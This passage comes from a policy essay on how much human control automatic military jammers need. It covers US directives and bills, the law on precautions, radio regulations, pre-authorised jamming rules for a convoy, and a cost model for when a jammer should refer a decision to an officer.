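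The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition is closer to having a human on the loop than a human in the loop. A jammer would meet it only if a person or a machine could observe the jammer's effect on both the drone and the receivers it was not targeting. The president also ordered a classified annex, so part of the policy may never become public.

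Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to the deaths of American troops, allies and civilians. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked for answers by 26 June to six questions about friendly fire, civilian harm, manipulation by opponents and what allies had been told.

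Gallego feared that an opponent might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, so that an ally would withdraw permission for US forces to use its bases or airspace. He did not mention jamming, but his concern applies to it well. A decoy that made an American jammer black out a host country's airport could lead that country to withdraw permission even if nobody was killed.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* treated the update as still to be done, and no new text appears to have been published by early December. The department may have finished an update without releasing it, but the 2023 version remains the public rule.

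Some proposals for the new text would affect jammers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a program that assigned targets to jammers on several aircraft could need its own review, even if each jammer only carried out instructions.

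Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that shortens other checks to get counter-drone systems to troops faster, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials will look for ways to speed up permission to use radio frequencies, partly with AI software that coordinates users of the spectrum. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

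The memo leaves the rules on operating these systems unchanged. Faster paperwork is not necessarily worse, since software may well find a conflict between two frequencies more reliably than a clerk would. But if the Federal Aviation Administration traced them correctly, the false collision warnings at Reagan National came from a counter-drone system operating outside agreed frequency limits, which a quicker agreement would not have prevented.

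### Bills that mostly leave jamming out

Members of Congress introduced several bills on autonomous weapons in 2026, and most of them would affect jamming only slightly. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop whenever the military uses an AI-enabled weapon with the intention to kill. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents this as a ban on machines deciding by themselves to kill a person. The bill would rarely apply to jamming a drone link, because such jamming is rarely intended to kill anyone.

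One clause in that bill would suit jamming better than the rest. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This amounts to requiring independent evidence, though the bill exempts missile defence.

A bill from U.S. Senator Mark Kelly defines the use of force as kinetic force, whether lethal or not. Jamming is not kinetic, so under that definition a requirement for human judgment over "the use of force" would not apply to it. The current directive expressly includes non-kinetic force, so for jammers the bill would offer less protection than current policy.

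A 2026 U.S. Senate bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would instead have the department grade each system by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians, with some exemptions. A jammer on the open sea could then receive a different grade from the same jammer beside an airport, whereas a category such as "non-lethal" would not distinguish between them.

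In June the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the Coons-Reed text in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association says the draft would require a way for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses. This would be especially useful for jamming, because its victims often don't know what happened to them. The draft's outright ban on acting without human judgment concerns lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

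None of this is law. The House narrowly passed its defence bill in July, but Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, as Defense Daily reported in *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a smaller measure that Congress has enacted on notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09. A waiver lets the department skip the senior review in an urgent case. A jammer that is exempt from the review needs no waiver, so the notices would not show how many exempt jammers the department has.

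### When jamming counts as an attack

The strictest legal duties to protect civilians apply to attacks but not to all military operations, so it matters whether jamming legally counts as an attack. Militaries call jamming "electronic attack", but the name does not determine its legal status. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", in offence or defence. The United States never ratified the protocol, though it accepts many of the same principles as customary law.

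Violence in this sense includes violent results, whatever the means, so releasing a poison is an attack even though nothing explodes. Lawyers who advise on jamming often borrow from the debate about cyber operations, where the best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international experts. The manual defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts would count a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts.

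By that test, jamming a drone's link so that it hovers for ten minutes is not an attack, because the link works again when the jammer stops. Jamming it over a market, when the operator expects the drone to fall on the crowd, probably is an attack, as is a microwave pulse that burns out a radar's circuits. Jamming satellite navigation near an airport is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether its planners should have expected a crash. They would know that thousands of flights have continued safely through interference, but they might also know that an aircraft is approaching a mountain in the dark.

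The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, would treat a cyber operation designed to disable a computer as an attack even if it caused no physical damage. But it has noted that lawyers have traditionally not regarded the jamming of radio communications as an attack. These positions are hard to reconcile now that software can disable a radar through either its antenna or its network, with the same result for its crew.

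Some duties apply even when jamming is not an attack. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and they must respect and protect medical services. An officer who knowingly jams ambulance radios could break the duty to medical services. The law protects civilians much less against ordinary disruption. If a town loses its telephones for a day and nobody is hurt, most lawyers would not count that loss when weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

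### What precautions would mean for an automatic jammer

Where jamming is an attack, Article 57 of the protocol requires the people who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, refrain from attacking if the expected harm is excessive, and warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

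"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a commander with more time and information must do more. A captain with 20 seconds before a missile arrives has no time to call the airport. The convoy's commander had all morning to ask the electricity company about its flights, so the short time available when the drone appeared would be a poor excuse for not asking.

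Most verification for an automatic jammer therefore has to happen before the mission. The commander and planners would have to find out which civilians use the band, give the jammer an up-to-date list of friendly and local flights, and limit the direction, power and duration of its jamming. They would also need some evidence of how often the classifier is wrong in surroundings like the mission's. A commander who relied on a manufacturer's claim of 99% accuracy without asking how it was measured might not have done everything feasible.

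Suspension is harder to automate. The duty begins when a mistake "becomes apparent", but the text does not specify to whom. If a jammer runs with no supervisor and no way to detect that ambulances have lost contact, the mistake may never become apparent to anyone on the jamming side. It would be perverse for that jammer's commander to be in a better legal position than one who had posted an observer. The sounder view is that providing some way to notice mistakes is itself a feasible precaution in most places where civilians live. This could be a person on the loop, a second receiver that monitors emergency channels, or a telephone number the ambulance service can ring.

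The article does not require a person to make the final decision to transmit, but it places these duties on people, so a force has to be able to identify who planned the jamming and what they knew. This is difficult when a machine selects from a broad class of targets over many hours, because the planners may have known little about any particular target. A narrow order is easier to check and to defend in law because its planners can usually know more about each target.

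### International radio rules

The law of armed conflict does not apply in peacetime, so a state whose airliners lose navigation near a border has to rely on the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio. Its constitution requires states to operate their stations without causing harmful interference to other members' radio services. The union's Radio Regulations define harmful interference to include any that endangers a radionavigation or other safety service. They also forbid false or misleading signals, which seems to cover spoofing.

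But Article 48 of the constitution leaves members "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Those installations must observe the measures against harmful interference only "so far as possible". A government that jams satellite navigation to protect a base from drones can argue that it had no other way to do so. The argument is weaker if the jamming reaches a neighbour's airport every day for a year and a narrower beam would have protected the base.

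Enforcement is even weaker. In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations Board asked Russia to stop interference with European satellites, but the union cannot punish a state that ignores such a request. The rules also do not distinguish between a transmission that an officer ordered and one that software started. They concern who suffers the interference, so whether a state complies does not depend on whether a human approved the jamming.

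### The UN talks and other governments

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat.

A system that can only jam would probably fall outside such rules if the negotiators keep the approach of their earlier drafts. Those drafts described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. A jammer can do all of this if jamming counts as engagement, but jammers are seldom designed to be lethal. China's 2018 position was narrower. It listed five characteristics, the first of which was a lethal payload.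 The Congressional Research Service likewise describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that engage and "destroy" a target.

The case for including jammers rests on wider definitions. The Red Cross definition covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and it leaves out the word "lethal". Whether it covers jammers would then depend on whether jamming counts as "force", as it does under the American directive. Almost any definition would cover a drone that jams an air-defence radar and then bombs it, because the jammer is part of a system that kills. Negotiators have an understandable reason to leave out other jammers, since states that already rely on automatic jammers to protect their ships would be less likely to sign a treaty that restricted them.

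Britain and NATO use phrases about as flexible as the American one. NATO's principles include appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. British policy since 2024 has called for "appropriate human oversight", and a related Ministry of Defence document calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A British officer could satisfy this wording by approving each target, or by setting limits and supervising the jammer, as long as the choice suited the context. Britain has also ratified the First Additional Protocol, so it must follow the treaty's precautions as well as customary law.

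The United States and China have come closer to an unqualified statement, though only orally. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

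Bessent's version, taken literally, would cover a decision to jam. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that a commander signed a set of rules the week before and switched the jammer on. In 2024 the two governments had made a narrower written commitment that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover jamming the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack.

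## Jamming rules approved in advance

Under a pre-authorised rule, a commander permits a machine to jam whenever stated conditions hold. The machine checks the conditions and transmits without further approval, so such rules are the obvious choice when there is too little time for a 40-second check. A commander who signs the rules a week before a mission can also think harder about jamming than an officer who has half a minute. How much human judgment the rules contain depends on what the commander knew about the place and how closely the stated conditions match the situations the commander had in mind.

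### Who can order jamming, and who can stop it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide authority over the spectrum between two roles. A coordinating authority, normally the operations directorate of the commander's staff, plans how the whole force will use the spectrum, sets priorities and issues the restricted frequency list. A control authority for electronic attack can order a jammer to transmit or to stop.

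Commanders should delegate this control authority to the lowest level that is aware of the other signals in the area, has positive control of the jammer, and can monitor and correct its transmissions. In an Army unit, an electronic warfare officer on the staff may exercise the authority for the commander, according to the U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023).

The monitoring condition is hard to meet with an automatic jammer. A commander can let software carry out an order, but cannot monitor or correct a jammer after losing contact with it. That is a good reason to limit how long a jammer may run alone.

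Stop orders come from the same authority. The U.S. Army has a standard format for a stop-jamming message and procedures for cancelling a planned jamming flight. A cancellation is routine if it is made more than six hours ahead. With less than six hours left, officers have to act at once and may bypass the normal chain of command. In the last hour, they use whatever is fastest, such as online chat or a voice call.

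These procedures depend on a crew to answer the call. A stop order to an uncrewed jammer has to reach it by radio, which the jamming may be blocking. Designers therefore need to keep a channel clear for the order and test it with the jammer running. People outside the unit, like the air traffic controllers in New Mexico, also need a quick way to ask for a halt.

### The restricted frequency list and the self-protection exception

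Frequency managers draft the restricted frequency list from requests by the operations, intelligence and communications staffs and by subordinate commands, then update and distribute it periodically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want units to report equipment that only receives, because nobody can find it by listening for transmissions.

The list has three categories. In normal military usage, "taboo" frequencies are so important that friendly forces must never deliberately jam them, as with international distress channels. "Protected" frequencies carry friendly traffic for a particular operation. "Guarded" frequencies carry enemy traffic that intelligence officers want to keep listening to, so a jammer may have to leave a plainly hostile link alone for a reason it could not detect with its own receiver.

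Only the coordinating authority or a delegate can lift a restriction, and only after deciding that the benefit of jamming outweighs the immediate importance of the information friendly forces would lose. This test doesn't mention civilians. Planners are supposed to consider them separately, through the host country's conditions, the law and their own estimate of the operation's limits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give safety-of-life networks and navigation systems as examples of these limits. A civilian frequency, such as one used by a town's ambulances, is on the list of restricted frequencies only if someone thinks to add it.

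The Joint Chiefs of Staff then add that the self-protection of friendly forces "has priority over all controls". This exception makes sense for a captain who can see a missile coming, because permission to use a listed frequency might come too late. It is riskier in software, where one mistaken label could switch off all the other limits.

A loose definition of self-protection would make that happen often. An enemy scout's camera is a sensor directed at the convoy, so the jammer might jam the ambulance frequency whenever a drone pointed its camera at the trucks. A safer rule would allow the exception only for a weapon already on its way and require evidence besides the classifier's label, such as the object's speed and heading. The exception also applies only to the force's own spectrum controls, because military doctrine cannot suspend the legal protection of medical services.

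### Permissions in mission data and automatic modes

Someone has to turn the commander's permission into data the jammer can use. When the jammer is in an automatic mode, every pairing of signal and response in its library is a permission to transmit.

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, specialists tailor these libraries to a region or a mission. Regional tailoring usually removes threats that the crew is unlikely to meet, which speeds up processing and leaves fewer signals for the software to confuse. Removing a threat also removes the jammer's permission to respond to it. If an opponent brings in a radar from another region, the library may have no entry for it.

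When a known emitter starts to behave differently, analysts must work out whether the opponent has given it a new capability or it has broken down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this validation the most important step in assessing a threat. Engineers who write a new response then use simulations, laboratory benches or test ranges to verify that it will work in combat. A response that defeats the enemy's radar can pass those tests and still cut off a nearby town's radios. Joint commands have to coordinate such changes separately because the changes can affect other people's communications, including those of aid organisations. A commander who reviews the library of responses should ask about their side effects as well as their success rates.

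A switch setting then determines how far the machine may act on these permissions. Little is public about the automatic modes of ships' jammers, but more is known about the missile controls on Aegis ships. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews write "doctrine statements" that set the conditions for an engagement, and then select a mode. In Auto-Special, the most automatic mode, the ship fires at whatever meets the conditions unless somebody stops it.

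Some aircraft defences offer a similar choice. The ALE-47, a widely used American dispenser, releases flares and chaff (thin metallic strips that confuse radar). In automatic mode, it releases them by itself when the aircraft's sensors detect a threat. In semi-automatic mode, it selects a response and waits for the crew's consent.

Changing a jammer's mode with a switch takes only a second, but the decision deserves careful thought because it can move a person from approving each use of jamming (in the loop) to supervising the machine and intervening if necessary (on the loop). A warship's captain might allow automatic jamming on the open sea, then load a narrower set of permissions before entering the Strait of Hormuz. If each change were logged, reviewers could later see who had made the decision.

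### The jammers that protected convoys from roadside bombs

Armed forces have already used automatic jamming under preset rules on a large scale. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents detonated bombs by radio, often with mobile phones or other cheap consumer devices. The U.S. Army bought jammers to block these triggers and protect its bases, convoys and soldiers on foot. American forces eventually used tens of thousands of them.

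People made the decisions in advance. Engineers chose which kinds of signal to block, specialists loaded the settings for each area, and crews switched the jammers on before they left base. Nobody could have approved each jamming transmission, because a detonation signal lasts a fraction of a second and the soldiers might have learned of it only from the explosion.

The jammers also interfered with friendly equipment. Crews found that radios lost range or stopped working, and the jamming could break the links to tracking systems and bomb-disposal robots. A crew that urgently needed to talk could switch the jammer off, but then had no protection against radio-controlled bombs. People living along the road could lose mobile phone service as a convoy passed. There is no good public count of these failures or of the lives the jammers saved. The U.S. Army calls its electronic warfare in these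 conflicts a success but gives no figures.

Lost expertise probably made the interference worse. By its own account, the U.S. Army stopped investing in electronic warfare skills in the early 1990s, so few soldiers knew how to fit a jammer and a radio into the same vehicle. In 2006 the Navy lent ground units a few hundred of its electronic warfare specialists. In 2007 the Pentagon put the Navy in charge of coordinating this kind of jammer across the armed forces, which had been buying different models, and in 2009 the Army created its own electronic warfare career field. Meanwhile, engineers changed the jammers' settings to leave friendly frequencies clear and designed later models to work better alongside radios.

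So preset rules were workable without approval of each transmission, but specialists had to keep correcting them. The experience is a weaker guide to selecting targets. A jammer that must decide which of two identical drones is hostile can misidentify them, whereas the bomb jammers blocked a kind of signal regardless of who was sending it. Their disruption also usually lasted only minutes in any one place, because the convoy moved on.

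### A model rule for the convoy

Suppose the convoy's commander signs the following rule on the morning of the journey. It allows the jammer on the uncrewed aircraft to jam a drone control link without further approval if all the conditions hold. Every number in the rule is an assumption.

| Condition | Limit | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Two named types of link that enemy scouts use, and nothing the classifier marks as unknown | A signal library |
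| Known flights | No friendly or local flight listed within 500 metres of the drone | This morning's flight list |
| Place | Drone within 2 kilometres of the convoy; predicted effect no wider than 3 kilometres and clear of the hospital and airport | Positions, a map and a model of how signals spread |
| Time | From 10:00 to 14:00 today, or until the last vehicle crosses the bridge if that is sooner | A clock and a message from the convoy |
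| Power | No more than the planners' estimate of what the task needs, with a fixed maximum | A limit the crew cannot change |
| Protected frequencies | Nothing on a restricted frequency list that is less than 24 hours old | The list and its date |
| Duration | Two minutes at a time, with a pause to check the effect; ten minutes in all for one link | A timer and a receiver |
| Loss of contact | No new jamming; anything under way ends at its two-minute limit | A regular signal from the convoy |

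The commander has chosen only a type of target, so under the Pentagon's directive the machine still selects the individual drones. The other conditions partly make up for the commander not choosing each drone. The machine can also check each of these conditions as a fact, whereas a rule to "jam hostile drones near the road" would leave it to decide what "hostile" and "near" meant.

When a listed threat appears, the software jams it as the commander intended, 30 seconds sooner than it would with an officer's check. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 600 metres in that time. The main danger is that the software could jam the electricity company's drones, which are the same make, and here the flight list matters more than the classifier. Suppose that over ten such journeys 300 drone links appear near the road, 30 of them hostile, and that the software again recognises 90% of the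 hostile links and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Without the list, it would jam 27 hostile drones and 13 or 14 harmless ones. If the list covers 240 of the 270 harmless flights, it would still jam 27 hostile drones but only one or two harmless ones. The commander would have to keep the list secret, because an opponent who learned the company's schedule could fly drones at the same times to avoid being jammed.

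Under this rule, the jammer reports an unlisted signal without jamming it and leaves the decision to the officer, who may have enough time to decide if the threat is a slow drone. The captain of a warship facing an unfamiliar missile might instead permit jamming of anything that approaches at a missile's speed, whatever its signal. But speed and heading can also mislead. In 2003, Patriot software mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles. Jamming an aircraft by mistake usually does less harm than shooting it down, so a captain on the open sea could reasonably accept a broader rule for jamming than for firing missiles.

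The rule withholds permission to jam a drone close to the hospital, even one outside the grounds, because the jamming might reach the hospital's radios. But if the officer can see that the drone is carrying explosives towards a ward, refusing to jam could kill the patients the restriction was meant to protect. When a rule withholds permission near a protected place, the machine should therefore pass the case to a person instead of dropping it.

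An airport is harder to cover with a rule than a hospital because aircraft move, so a boundary on a map is not enough. In the United States, a base commander has to plan the defence in advance and coordinate it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) said commanders tell the FAA which electromagnetic equipment they intend to use and make sure it will not interfere with nearby airports.

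DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that five departments agreed in November on a more unified version of this process. The FAA will quickly assess proposed counter-drone systems, supply data on any unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If concerns remain, it can restrict the airspace, which keeps aircraft away while still allowing the jammer to operate. That works for a planned event but could delay an air ambulance. The departments have not published the agreement, and the FAA's account of the false warnings at Reagan National is a reason not to rely on agreed limits alone. A call to the control tower before each activation would be a useful extra condition.

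Rules approved in advance are hardest to rely on when the command link breaks. For jamming from crewed aircraft, if the officer who requested the mission can no longer reach the crew, the U.S. Army has them continue with the mission as originally requested. It suggests that the request include instructions for lost communications. A crew can still notice that something has gone wrong, but an uncrewed jammer that carried on might jam ambulance radios with nobody able to stop it.

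Stopping immediately also has a drawback, because the opponent could then silence the jammer just by cutting its link. The model rule is a compromise that limits the harm from an unsupervised mistake to two minutes of jamming but leaves the convoy unprotected against any drone that arrives later. A commander who expected an attack on the link might add a separate permission to continue jamming weapons in flight. The jammer can also cut its own link, so the crew should test the jammer and the link together before they leave.

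### Jamming that leaves protected frequencies clear

Engineers can also shape the jamming signal itself to avoid certain frequencies, which may help when an operator overlooks a restricted frequency or the software has the wrong list. Rosamilia, Aubry and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks*, designed jamming that covers a wide band but leaves gaps where friendly radios and radars are operating. The jammer pauses now and then to listen, compares the signals it receives with a stored library of friendly emitters, and puts gaps where it finds a match. They developed one version with finer control over the interference and a faster one for surroundings that change quickly.

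The signals met the requirements in simulations and in a bench test with real radio equipment. The gaps were less effective when lower-resolution hardware turned the digital design into a radio signal. A force that buys a cheaper transmitter may therefore get less protection than the software's designers intended, so it should measure the finished jammer.

This kind of limit would have helped the crews in Iraq who had to choose between a jammer and a radio. It would help the town less, because the library of Rosamilia and colleagues contains friendly emitters, and an ambulance radio would be missing unless somebody had added it. A jammer that left gaps only for the transmitters it could hear might also jam a satellite navigation receiver, which never transmits, or the radio of an ambulance crew waiting for a call, which may be silent for an hour. Such receivers need a permanent gap, so the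 Joint Chiefs of Staff are right to want receive-only equipment reported.

An opponent can also use the gaps. If enemy scouts move their control link to the ambulance frequency, the jammer cannot jam that link without also jamming the ambulances' radios. The coordinating authority then has to decide whether to lift the restriction. A machine should not make that decision by itself, because its sensors cannot measure how many patients are waiting.

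### Project Spectrum Strike

The Pentagon wants software to handle another kind of advance permission, the approval to use radio frequencies. In June 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, opened a contest for such software with $2 million in prizes. The unit's *Project Spectrum Strike* describes the current process as manual, sequential and paper-based. Approval can take 75 to 180 days, and the unit wants to cut that to less than five.

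The main way to save time is a standing library of approved activities. Military units could request a routine activity with one click if it posed no significant risk outside the department's property. For other requests, AI agents would read the forms, apply each agency's rules, approve low-risk cases and send high-risk ones to people. The Defense Innovation Unit wants a person to supervise the process ("on the loop") without constantly taking part in it ("in the loop"). An Army armoured brigade would be the first to use the software.

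Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems also covers Spectrum Strike. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the department will support the project so that it includes these systems' frequency needs. Officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requesting unit notifies the secretary's office.

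This kind of approval determines whether equipment may transmit on certain frequencies in a certain place, not whether a particular drone is hostile, so Spectrum Strike would not let software decide to jam. But Spectrum Strike would help set the limits for jammers, and a mistaken approval could affect every later transmission that relied on it.

The contest's most important requirement is that the software never miss a critical problem with flight safety or satellite navigation. Software could meet this requirement by sending every request to a person, but the five-day target rules that out. A test also cannot prove that the software never misses. If evaluators gave it, say, 1,000 dangerous requests and it caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The unit planned to use simulated data in its final demonstration at Fort Carson, Colorado,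 in August, and real requests may be more unusual. The requirement is still a useful target, as long as nobody later cites a perfect score as proof that the approvals are safe.

The unit also wants software that predicts the combined interference from many transmitters. This is hard to judge from paper forms, because each official sees one request at a time. Software that rejected a thirtieth jammer because of its combined interference with the first twenty-nine could help prevent a build-up like the one in the Gulf.

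Reusing approvals is riskier. According to ExecutiveGov, officials must use another service's or agency's existing documents to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. This saves them from checking again whether the equipment works. But the same jammer might be harmless at a desert base and dangerous beside an airport, even when the threat is the same. Officials should reuse the measurements of what the jammer transmits, but reassess who is near enough to be affected.

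### Old lists, surprises and rules that nobody cancels

An automatic jammer applies its restricted frequency list even if the list is outdated. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the armed services were keeping separate lists of the military sites that have legal authority to defend themselves against drones, and the lists disagreed about some of the sites. A restricted frequency list can go wrong in the same way when several staffs hold copies.

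The remedy is a single list of protected frequencies, with a named owner and a date that the machine can read. Under the model rule, the jammer loses its permission to jam when the list is more than 24 hours old. This protects the ambulance service if it changed its frequency yesterday, but it also lets an opponent stop the jammer by blocking the update. A commander could allow a narrower fallback, such as jamming only armed drones close to the convoy. Adding every possible frequency to the list is not a good solution. The U.S. Army describes it as a concise list, and there would be little left to jam if every office protected all its channels.

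Surprises are harder to fix, because a situation can meet all the rule's conditions even when the commander's reason for the rule doesn't apply. Suppose a river floods while the convoy is passing the town, and a rescue team arrives from the next valley with drones of a listed make. The team isn't on the morning's flight list, and its drones fly close to the road because people are stranded there. The jammer would follow its rule exactly and jam the drones, stopping their search for survivors.

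Planners can find some of these cases beforehand by asking people outside the staff, such as the ambulance service or an officer playing the opponent, to invent situations in which the rule would do harm. They can then rehearse the worst ones, as army staffs already rehearse resolving conflicts over frequencies. Rehearsal will not reveal everything, so the rule also needs to lapse when events stop resembling the plan. For example, the machine could reasonably stop and request a decision if three matching drones appeared in ten minutes when the commander had expected one all day.

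Rules approved in advance can go out of date. In December 2025 the Pentagon replaced about ten separate, outdated memoranda on defending American bases against drones, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Those memoranda had become too weak for the threat, but old permissions to jam can also become too broad. A unit may get permission to jam around a port because of one week's attacks and still be jamming there months later because nobody is responsible for cancelling the permission.

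An expiry date means that anyone who wants the jamming to continue must justify it. The model rule ends at 14:00, or earlier if the convoy has crossed the bridge. A rule that lasts longer could require a named commander to write down each week why it is still necessary. Renewal can become a formality, especially if the form is already filled in. It helps to show the commander how often the rule caused jamming in the past week, how many of those cases later proved mistaken, and who complained.

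Even good records may not show whether a rule is still necessary. In Iraq and Afghanistan, many bomb-makers turned to wires and pressure plates, which a radio jammer cannot stop. If they gave up radio triggers because of the jammers, they might have gone back to radio as soon as the convoys switched the jammers off. So a month without radio-controlled bombs would not have proved to a commander that the jammers were disrupting phones and radios for nothing.

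## Thresholds for asking a person, and time-limited vetoes

The convoy's rule already passes some cases to the officer, such as an unlisted signal or a drone close to the hospital. A supervisory threshold extends this idea by setting a level of doubt, novelty or possible harm above which the machine must ask a person, while it handles everything else alone. Annett and Giordano similarly propose compulsory human checkpoints at defined points of escalation, with deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. But a warship in the Strait of Hormuz can face a high risk with little time to act, so its captain needs a way to weigh the risk against the time pressure.

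### What should make the machine ask

Designers could tie a request to any of the following conditions. The settings are assumptions.

| Trigger | Setting | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Score below 90% | Weak or ambiguous signals | Wrong identifications with a high score |
| Unfamiliar signal | Unlike anything in the library | New or altered equipment | A harmless drone of a familiar make |
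| Large area of effect | Wider than 3 kilometres | Harm to people far from the target | Harm close to the target |
| Protected user nearby | Hospital, airport or emergency frequency within reach | Harm to anyone on the lists | Harm to anyone missing from them |
| Long duration | More than ten minutes on one link | Jamming that has outlived its purpose | Harm in the first ten minutes |

A low-confidence trigger is the easiest to build because the classifier already produces a score, but it cannot catch mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. An unfamiliar-signal trigger can catch some of these if the software separately measures how far a signal lies from the classifier's training examples. However, a new emitter may leave little time to ask the officer, as Haigh's warning in Shephard Media implies. The officer may also know no more about the signal than the software does, and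 an opponent could transmit one new signal after another to keep the officer busy.

The area and protected-user triggers do not depend on the identification, so a convincing decoy would not stop them from working. They also apply where a mistake would do the most harm. Near a town, checking the cases that the protected-user trigger flags is probably the best use of an officer's time.

A duration trigger causes almost no delay, because the jammer is already running. If the officer gets a request at eight minutes to continue past ten, there are two minutes to check while the convoy stays protected. Cowen and Williams worry about automation that quietly compensates for a growing problem and then fails suddenly, such as an uncrewed boat that keeps adding engine power to hold its position when seaweed has fouled its propeller. For the same reason, a jammer that keeps raising its power against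 the same link should report the trend well before it reaches its limit, especially since the extra power may reach more of the town.

If any one trigger is enough, the system will ask a person often. For example, if each of the five triggers applies to a tenth of the jammer's proposals, independently of the others, at least one will apply to 41% of proposals. Designers could make every trigger less sensitive, but then some dangerous cases would go unchecked along with the harmless ones. They would do better to weigh the chance and harm of a mistake against the downsides of asking.

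### When asking is worth the delay

Take a single proposal to jam. Let p be the chance that the target is valid, B the benefit of jamming it at once, and H the harm of jamming a wrong one. If the machine acts alone, the average result is:

pB − (1 − p)H

If it asks, the result also depends on the officer. Let a be the chance that the officer approves a valid target, r the chance that the officer approves a wrong one, s the share of the benefit left after the delay, and c the cost of the officer's attention. The average result is then:

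pasB − (1 − p)rH − c

Not jamming yields 0. Asking is better than acting alone when:

(1 − p)(1 − r)H > pB(1 − as) + c

The left side is the harm the officer prevents by refusing wrong targets. The right side is the benefit lost through delay and mistaken refusals, plus the burden on the officer's attention.

Suppose p = 0.95, B = 10, a = 0.95, s = 0.6 and c = 0.1. The units are arbitrary. A careful officer approves three in ten wrong targets (r = 0.3), and a careless one approves nine in ten (r = 0.9). Letting the machine act alone yields 9.5 − 0.05H. Asking the careful officer yields 5.315 − 0.015H, and asking the careless one yields 5.315 − 0.045H.

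| Harm of a mistake (H) | Act alone | Ask the careful officer | Ask the careless officer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | Act alone |
| 150 | 2.0 | 3.1 | −1.4 | Ask, if the officer is careful |
| 250 | −3.0 | 1.6 | −5.9 | Ask, if the officer is careful |
| 400 | −10.5 | −0.7 | −12.7 | Do not jam |

With the careful officer, the machine does best to act alone when H is below about 120, to ask when H is between about 120 and 354, and not to jam when H is higher. Nobody can measure H that precisely, but a commander can use the ratios. Asking is best when a wrongful jamming would be roughly 12 to 35 times as bad as a correct one would be good.

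The machine acting alone breaks even when H is 190. Between 190 and 354, jamming is worthwhile only if a careful officer checks the machine's decision. People who object that human checks slow a force down tend to overlook these cases.

Asking the careless officer is never the best choice. It is better than letting the machine act alone only when H is above 837, and at those values not jamming is better than both. Suppose H is 250 and the commander, believing the officer is careful, sets the machine to ask and expects an average gain of 1.6 per proposal. If the officer is careless, rubber-stamping turns that into an average loss of 5.9, compared with a loss of 3.0 if the machine acted alone.

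How good does the officer have to be? Asking can be the best choice for some value of H only if:

r < as − c/(pB)

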